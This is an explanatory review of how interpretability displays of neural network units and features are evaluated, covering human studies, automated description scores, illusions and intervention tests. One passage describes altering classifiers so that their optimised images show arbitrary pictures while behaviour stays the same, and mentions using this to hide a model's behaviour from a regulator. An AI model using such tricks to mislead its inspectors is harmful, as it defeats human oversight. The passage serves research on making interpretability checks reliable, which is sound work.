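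This is good evidence against an earlier claim that random mixtures of units are as meaningful as single units. However, the comparison included only random directions, and carefully chosen directions might be more readable than the units.

### Choosing the image that excites a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could predict a unit's activity. Each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and nine with the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate the unit. The reference images were either photographs or images optimised with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

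The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as in many published displays, accuracy fell to about 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. Units that looked especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, so hand-picked examples don't seem to explain the results.

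Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that people mainly want to know how units respond to natural images. But participants could also pick the right image without working out what the unit responds to. If all nine photographs show trains, choosing the train works whether the unit responds to wheels, windows or rails.

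*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a task designed so that this strategy doesn't work. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a square patch in each. They placed one patch where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 people online, and the two lead researchers also took the test.

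| Task | No reference images | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | about 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Choose between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with it minus the probability without it. The utility of optimised images was about 32 percentage points in the first task but only 7 in the second. Comparing the 67% accuracy in the second task with guessing would have made the benefit look more than twice as large. People could do fairly well in that task without any display, because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background. A simple rule that kept the most prominent object visible was right 63% of the time.

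Optimised images did no better than photographs in the second task, which should have favoured them because they are supposed to isolate what excites a unit. Photographs lost their lead from the first task, which suggests that part of that lead came from a general resemblance between the reference and test images.

### Larger networks and harder images

Superposition is less necessary in a network with more units, so its units might be easier to read. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating the first task with 767 units from nine image classifiers and more than 1,900 participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images.

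With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. None was easier to read than InceptionV1, the oldest and smallest, and the two newest designs were slightly harder to read. The study found no trend towards readability, but even its largest network is small by current standards, so it can't show what happens at much larger scales.

The difficulty of the test images made a much larger difference. Normally, the two photographs came from the extreme ends of a unit's range. For two networks, the researchers also tried less extreme pairs, in which the higher-scoring photograph activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the images did. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised images. Units that were easy in the original task were not necessarily easy in the harder one.

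Participants seem to have learned what drives a unit to its maximum, but not how it behaves more generally. The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its maximum and to another at lower levels. The researchers found no sign of this, because the activations tapered off smoothly instead of forming a separate group at the top.

Displays of recurrent networks have the same weakness if they list only the phrases that activate a unit most strongly. The sentiment unit, for example, would be easy to interpret from a list of glowing reviews. In a harder test, readers would predict which of two lukewarm reviews gives the unit the higher value.

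### Do readers agree with one another?

Researchers often measure agreement between readers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of trials in which two readers give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. With two equally common answers, p_e is 0.5, so readers who agree in 70% of trials have a kappa of 0.4. In the task with covered patches, Zimmermann and colleagues found average kappas of at most 0.40. Participants who saw optimised images were relatively inconsistent with one another.

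Even this moderate agreement doesn't show that people understood the display. The researchers compared participants' choices with those made by simple rules, and the closest match was a rule that kept the most eye-catching part of the photograph visible. Two people may therefore agree because the same part of a picture catches their attention, whatever the reference images show.

Expertise in neural networks made little difference. Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than laypeople but found no significant difference. Their group of 23 was too small to rule one out. In the task with covered patches, the two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6% better than the online participants. This is less surprising for images of everyday things, since laypeople also know what those look like. The result may not hold for displays of chess positions or source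 code.

### Comparing a unit's top images automatically

Testing visualisations on people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automated measures and compare them with human answers.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, did this with an interpretability index. It takes the five images that most strongly activate a unit and averages the similarity between them:

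II(u) = average of sim(x_j, x_k) over pairs of the five images

Their main measure of similarity compares the two images' activations in a second image network, layer by layer. The index has no natural unit of measurement, so it can rank network units but can't show that any one of them is readable.

To compare the measure with human judgments, Klindt and colleagues had a program take the same test as the participants. It chose the test photograph with the closest match among the nine reference images. They scored how well it predicted people's choices by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The score reached 0.71 in the earlier layers of the network ResNet50 but was lower in later layers. The measure is therefore a rough substitute for human readers, and only where units respond to fairly simple patterns.

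They then used the index on an early layer to compare units with other directions. To find these directions, they grouped activation vectors into clusters and took the direction of each cluster's centre. The cluster directions had a higher average index than the units. This doesn't contradict the rotation test, because the cluster directions were chosen to fit the data, not at random.

The index measures whether images look alike, not whether a person can tell what they have in common. A unit that responds to pairs of things might have shoes, earrings and headlights among its top images, and would get a low index although many people would spot the pattern. Five nearly identical photographs would get a high index without showing which part of the image the unit responds to. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead compares the meaning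 of the example images. It calculates separate scores, including one for how clear their common theme is and one for whether they show several unrelated things, and tests in user studies whether these scores match people's perceptions.

### Scoring written descriptions

For language models, the automated reader is usually another language model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains its steps. The researchers run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 that activate a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 receives these texts with the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A simulator, also GPT-4, then uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The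 score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In the text "don't stop won't stop at the bus stop", its activation would be 1 on the first two occurrences of "stop" and 0 everywhere else. Two incomplete descriptions of this feature would perform as follows.

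| Description | Words predicted to be active | Share of predictions that are right | Share of active words found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | all three "stop"s | 67% | 100% | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" | the first "stop" | 100% | 50% | 0.65 |

Each description makes one mistake, but the broader one gets the higher score. EleutherAI criticises the method for this bias towards descriptions that are too broad, and its own software uses simpler questions. In detection, a language model predicts whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model is given a passage with some tokens marked and is used to check whether they fit the description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that this software costs about 150 times less to run than the original method, and that the two systems dominate current practice.

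How well the scores agree with human judgments is only partly known. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people preferred descriptions with higher scores, but the simulator was worse than people at predicting activations. OpenAI wrote in its announcement (reposted by AI Singapore, 2024) that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than humans did.

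A description may score poorly because the neuron responds to several unrelated things, which no short description can cover. Bills and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that were easy to describe. In one layer, these had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The search adjusted the directions to raise this score, so some of the improvement may be specific to the simulator.

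Someone who can predict when a neuron is active may still not know what it does. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and a description of its activity fits both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether GPT-4's descriptions identified concepts that the neurons pass on to the rest of the model. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no success in this causal test.

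Another method reverses the test by having a language model write new text to fit the description. The score is how much more active the unit is on this text than on unrelated text. Atkinson and Feucht describe a version that recovered 88% of the known correct descriptions for artificial units. They suspect this figure is too high, because the texts used to find the descriptions came from the same data set as the artificial units.

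### Scoring well without reading the description

High scores can also come from how the test examples were made. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In 91.3% of the active examples, cropping put the strongest activation exactly in the middle of the text. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked therefore had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

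The stored tests did not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. With randomly placed marks in the inactive examples, the rule scored 0.880, still above the language models' average. OpenAI's data had a similar problem, because the five passages that activated each neuron most always came first. Predicting activity only on those five passages gave an average score of 0.227 for 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160.

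These results don't show that the language models used such shortcuts. GPT-4 was never given the order of the passages. Chen also found that one scoring model ranked 49 features in a similar order whether or not the strongest activation was in the middle, so comparisons between features may be sound even if the scores are inflated.

On text cropped at random positions, that model scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when they were shuffled among the features. An open model with 8 billion weights scored 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain real information. Chen recommends reporting, alongside every result, the best score that a rule can get without the description, much as the human experiments report accuracy without reference images.

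Current practice still has some of the older weaknesses. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o grades 100 features by reading only the passages that activate each one most strongly. The features come from a pool already filtered by strength and number of activations, so the average grade doesn't describe all the features. The paper does check GPT-4o's grades against those of human annotators.

### A stricter standard

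*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five tiers of evidence for interpretation methods in general. The first requires that the model predicts well, that the method describes it accurately, and that the result is relevant to a particular reader's task. The second requires review by independent domain experts. The third requires results that are stable and mean the same thing to different groups of readers. The fourth requires tests on dozens of varied tasks, and the fifth requires new predictions that later experiments confirm.

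None of the four methods Sanchez and Yu graded fully met all five tiers. The best, a method for finding interactions between variables such as genes, fully met three tiers and partly met the other two. Yu helped to develop this method and it inspired the framework, so its good grades are not surprising. Another method, which traces how a language model classifies pathology reports for prostate cancer, partly met four tiers. Sanchez and Yu point out that its results describe the flow of computation, not a clinical rationale, and that there is no clear evidence that doctors can consistently translate one into the other. The reader's expertise matters a great deal here, unlike in the tests with photographs.

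They don't grade displays of single units, but their second tier suggests a way to improve tests of those displays. In a study of heart disease, biologists reviewed gene interactions without knowing which ones the method had ranked highly and which were middling or random. A similar test could show some participants the display of a different unit from the one they are predicting, as Chen did with shuffled descriptions. None of the three studies with human participants included this condition, so they can't show how much of people's accuracy depends on seeing the right display.

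## Can a visualisation be readable and still mislead about the network?

A visualisation can be readable and still mislead about the network. Readability tests mostly measure whether a reader can predict when a unit is active. A reader can do well on them even if the visualisation misrepresents how the network handles ordinary inputs, or if the same method would produce an equally readable visualisation of an untrained network.

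### Optimised images that show anything

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered image classifiers so that the images optimised to activate their units changed completely, while the classifiers handled photographs almost exactly as before.

Their first method uses two output units of InceptionV1, D for doughnuts and F for feathers. The researchers trained an extra unit, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image under optimisation. This is an easy task, because optimised images start as noise and never come to look like photographs. Three more units combine these signals. With a large constant k, we can write them as

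B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

With made-up activations and k = 100, the circuit works as follows.

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimised image | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

For photographs, A copies the feather unit. During optimisation, A can rise only if D rises, so the procedure produces a picture of a doughnut for a unit that does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used the circuit to swap the pictures of all the output units, and used a variant to make units' pictures show the Mona Lisa. Altering every output unit reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

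The second method needs no extra classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a term to each unit in one layer of another network, ResNet50. The term has a bias so negative that it stays at zero for photographs and takes over only at extreme activations. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly the same optimised image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

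A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator, though Geirhos and colleagues think this may rarely be plausible. Ordinary networks may also process optimised images differently from photographs, even without a circuit designed to do so.

To find out, the researchers took the optimised image for each output unit of an unaltered InceptionV1 and recorded the activations it produced in earlier layers. They compared these with the activations for photographs of the same class, using a rank correlation, which compares the order of the units from most to least active. They rescaled the result to

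(s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

where s_opt is the similarity between the optimised image and photographs of its class, s_same is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the optimised image for "cat" resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of aeroplanes do. The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

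Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images don't explain how networks process natural images. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since an optimised image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. But the mismatch extends to the middle layers, whose units respond to parts of objects, and a good image of a cat should be processed there much like a photograph of one. The result covers only output units, so it doesn't settle how well optimised images represent hidden units.

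### What the most exciting image leaves out

Better optimisation would not solve every problem. Suppose a reader knows exactly which images activate a unit most and least, knows both activations, and has to predict the unit's activation for other images. Guessing the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range between them. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the display guarantees a smaller maximum error. For any unit and any way of reading the display, there is a unit with the same two images whose activation on some input differs from the prediction by at least half the range.

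Two units can have identical displays and still respond differently to other images. Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂, each from 0 to 1. One unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both have their lowest activation, 0, when both pixels are black and their highest, 1, when both are white, so displays of these two extremes are the same for both units. But if only the first pixel is white, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. From the displays alone, a reader can't tell whether a unit's activation for that image is closer to the minimum or the maximum. With only one pixel, the activation of this kind of unit would follow a straight line, which the two known points would determine.

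This theorem is about guarantees, so optimised images can still be useful. They clearly helped people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, so real units seem to be more regular than the theorem's worst case. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside real examples.

### Patterns that come from the text

Real examples can mislead too. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most strongly activated a unit in the last layer. Among questions from Quora, unit 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking out an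 object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A reader who saw only one of these lists would have a clear idea of what the unit does, but that idea would depend on which list they saw.

To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for units, 82% of the lists for random directions and 14% of the lists of random sentences. The similar rates for units and random directions fit the argument about rotations, since nothing in BERT's last-layer vector gives single units a special role. On average, each unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

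Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often close together and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in two collections come from different places. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, with some finding a pattern in little more than half the lists and one averaging 1.6 patterns per list.

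A domain includes a set of objects, which here are sentences. The label "questions about songs" may let a reader predict unit 221's activity quite well on Quora questions but fail completely on novels. The display is then interpretable relative to the Quora questions but not the novels, so it is a mistake to say that the unit represents songs without naming the domain. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds a related problem with automated scores for written descriptions, which vary mostly with choices in the testing procedure. The choices it examines include the text collection and the random draw of examples.

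Some patterns do hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five groups by a unit's activation and counted common words in each group. For 1.9% of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose in all four collections. Chance would produce a steady trend about 1.7% of the time in one collection, and hardly ever in all four. A pattern that holds in all four is much better evidence about the network than a list of ten striking sentences.

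### Distances on a flat map

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used UMAP to plot the sentences in two dimensions, where the four collections formed separate clusters. A linear classifier trained on the original vectors could distinguish most of the collections, which confirmed that the projection hadn't created the separation.

This check is necessary because a page can't preserve all the distances in a space with many dimensions. At most three points on a page can be equally far from one another, while a space of 768 dimensions, like BERT's, can have 769. Suppose a network represents four topics as points, each at a distance of 1 from the others. The most even arrangement on a page is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. A reader would think some topics were more closely related than others, although they are all equally far apart in the network.

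A projection can also hide structure. A ring of the seven days of the week looks like a line when viewed edge-on. If Monday is at one end, Tuesday overlaps with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. A reader might conclude that the network does not distinguish the days in each pair, even though their positions on the ring are well separated.

Popular nonlinear projections have their own distortions. t-SNE adjusts its scale to the local density of the points, so it may draw a tight cluster and a loose one at about the same size. Cluster size on the map is therefore poor evidence of how varied the underlying activations are, and distances and spreads need to be measured in the original space.

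### Readable features in random networks

A display method can also produce readable results by itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored these descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked words.

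In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but they were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers ran the trained model but replaced each word's embedding with new random numbers every time the word occurred. The scores then fell almost to chance.

Even in a random network, a word normally enters as the same vector each time, and the random layers preserve much of what makes that vector distinctive. This may be why a sparse autoencoder can find a direction for "papers" or "trainers" although the network has learned nothing about either. The description of one feature from a randomised Pythia model began "Adjectives describing size", but the feature activated on the word "small" in all three of its strongest examples. Someone who read only the description might think the network had grouped "small" with "large" and "tiny".

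In a forum discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter similarly argued that features for single words are the easiest to describe, so they can produce high scores in any network. The discussion also quotes a 2023 control in which Anthropic found many single-word features in a one-layer model with random weights, but couldn't make much sense of the other features. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words in trained models, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few.

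Other tests separate trained and random networks better. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, repeated the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B. The trained model's features had only slightly higher description scores, but they did much better on most tests that used labelled data, such as identifying a text's language or topic. Classifiers that used the layer's activations directly were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one. Since the random network's accuracy was also high, information that a classifier can read out of a network may already have been present in the input text.

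Another check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point and see whether the same features appear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores for features from a random version of GPT-2, but those features didn't reappear after retraining.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Using descriptions of this version's features, a language model identified the passages where they were active with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.5 for guessing.

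The constraint leaves a lot of room for learning, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction that training favours, far above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers instead kept the encoder's directions fixed at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The comparison still shows that a score of 0.88 doesn't require freely learned directions.

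Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, with some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation. They recovered mainly the most common features, so a list of readable features could omit nearly all the rare ones.

### A coffee feature that activates on coffins

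A description can fit nearly all of a feature's activity and still miss something important. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines features from publicly available sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1. The feature in the title looks like a feature for coffee but is also active on coffins, perhaps partly because the two words share their first four letters.

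Such an exception would barely lower a standard description score. Suppose that one in a hundred of the passages that activate the feature is about coffins and the rest are about coffee. A test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages would contain, on average, half a coffin passage, so the description "coffee" would lose only about half a percentage point. A reader who saw the strongest examples might never see a passage about coffins.

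Ronge and colleagues say that part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input and if changing it changes the concept's role in the output. Barez and colleagues use a similar definition. A coffee feature that also activates on coffins could meet both conditions, since neither requires it to stay inactive when the concept is absent. Anyone who labels a feature "coffee" should therefore also test it on similar inputs that don't contain the concept, including words with similar spellings.

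The second condition, about changing the model, is still valuable because experiments on the network can rule out many of the failures described so far. In each of those failures, researchers checked the display only by observing activations.

### Changing the activity

To test a display by intervention, researchers change the activity that it describes and check whether the output changes as the display predicts. If d is the direction of a proposed feature, with length 1, they can set the activation vector's component along it to a chosen value c:

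h′ = h + (c − h·d) d

Changing the activity's component along d leaves the activity perpendicular to d the same. If d represents whether a sentence's subject is plural, setting the component to its usual value for singular subjects should make "greets" more likely and "greet" less likely, without changing the sentence's topic.

A test called RAVEL measures both kinds of prediction. For example, researchers replace some of a model's feature values at "Paris" with those at "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

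Even the RAVEL test doesn't show that the individual features are right. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, an autoencoder that had to stay close to random directions scored 0.73, an ordinary one scored 0.72, and random dictionary directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. This is probably because RAVEL searches for a set of features that has the desired effect when replaced together. With 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, many different sets can produce nearly the same change. The test is therefore better evidence about the combined edit than about the label on any one feature.

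The size of the change also matters. Ronge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic set a feature for transit infrastructure in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum. Before the change, the model answered "Walk" when asked how to get to a nearby grocery store. Afterwards, it suggested walking across the bridge. This shows that the feature can push the model towards bridges, but the feature never reaches such a value without intervention, so we may learn as little about the model's ordinary behaviour from this effect as from an optimised image. In their own experiments on Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the size of the change and the context.

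### What an intervention leaves open

An edit can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use the proposed feature. Take a hypothetical layer with two units. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later unit uses it. The second makes plural verbs more likely, but is always 0 in ordinary text. Suppose a display shows the component of the layer's activity along the direction d = (0.71, 0.71). This component is 0.71 for plural subjects and −0.71 for singular ones, so d looks like a perfect indicator of grammatical number.

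Now take a singular sentence, with the state (−1, 0), and set its component along d to the plural value:

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The second unit is now active, and the model favours a plural verb. The display has passed both the prediction and intervention tests, although neither unit helps the network choose verbs in ordinary text. Changing the two units separately, or checking whether the network ever produces a state like (0, 1), would reveal the problem.

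Researchers dispute how far this undermines real experiments. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping components along a learned direction can create illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Both arguments are a reason for researchers to report how they found a direction as well as what happened when they changed it.

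Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers who make a claim about a network should specify the quantity they want to know, the intervention that would reveal it, and the alternatives their evidence can't distinguish. They give the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, that layer contains information about refusal. But an earlier part of the network might cause both the activations and the refusals, in which case changing the layer would not affect whether the model refuses.

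If changing the layer alters how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusals on the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may also affect refusals, and the layer's effect may not carry over to new kinds of prompt. An average over many prompts doesn't show what would have happened on any one of them, so claims about a single answer need more evidence, such as a claim that the model would have refused a certain request if a component's value had been higher.

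The experiments available determine which alternative explanations researchers can rule out. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised. You can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. Similarly, if every change that researchers make to a model's activations alters both the sentiment and the topic of its text, they can't tell which of the two a feature represents. They need a change that affects one but not the other.

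Lakretz and colleagues' experiment on number units in an LSTM shows how to make such a claim precise. The intervention is to set unit 776 to zero, and the quantity is how often the model chooses the right verb. With the unit set to zero, the model was much worse at agreement with distant plural subjects. The experiment alone doesn't show whether the unit stores the number or controls other units that do. The unit's gates and outgoing weights support the explanation that it stores the number, but other units carry number too. A display of unit 776 could therefore be labelled "keeps track of distant plural subjects", but not "the network's representation of number".
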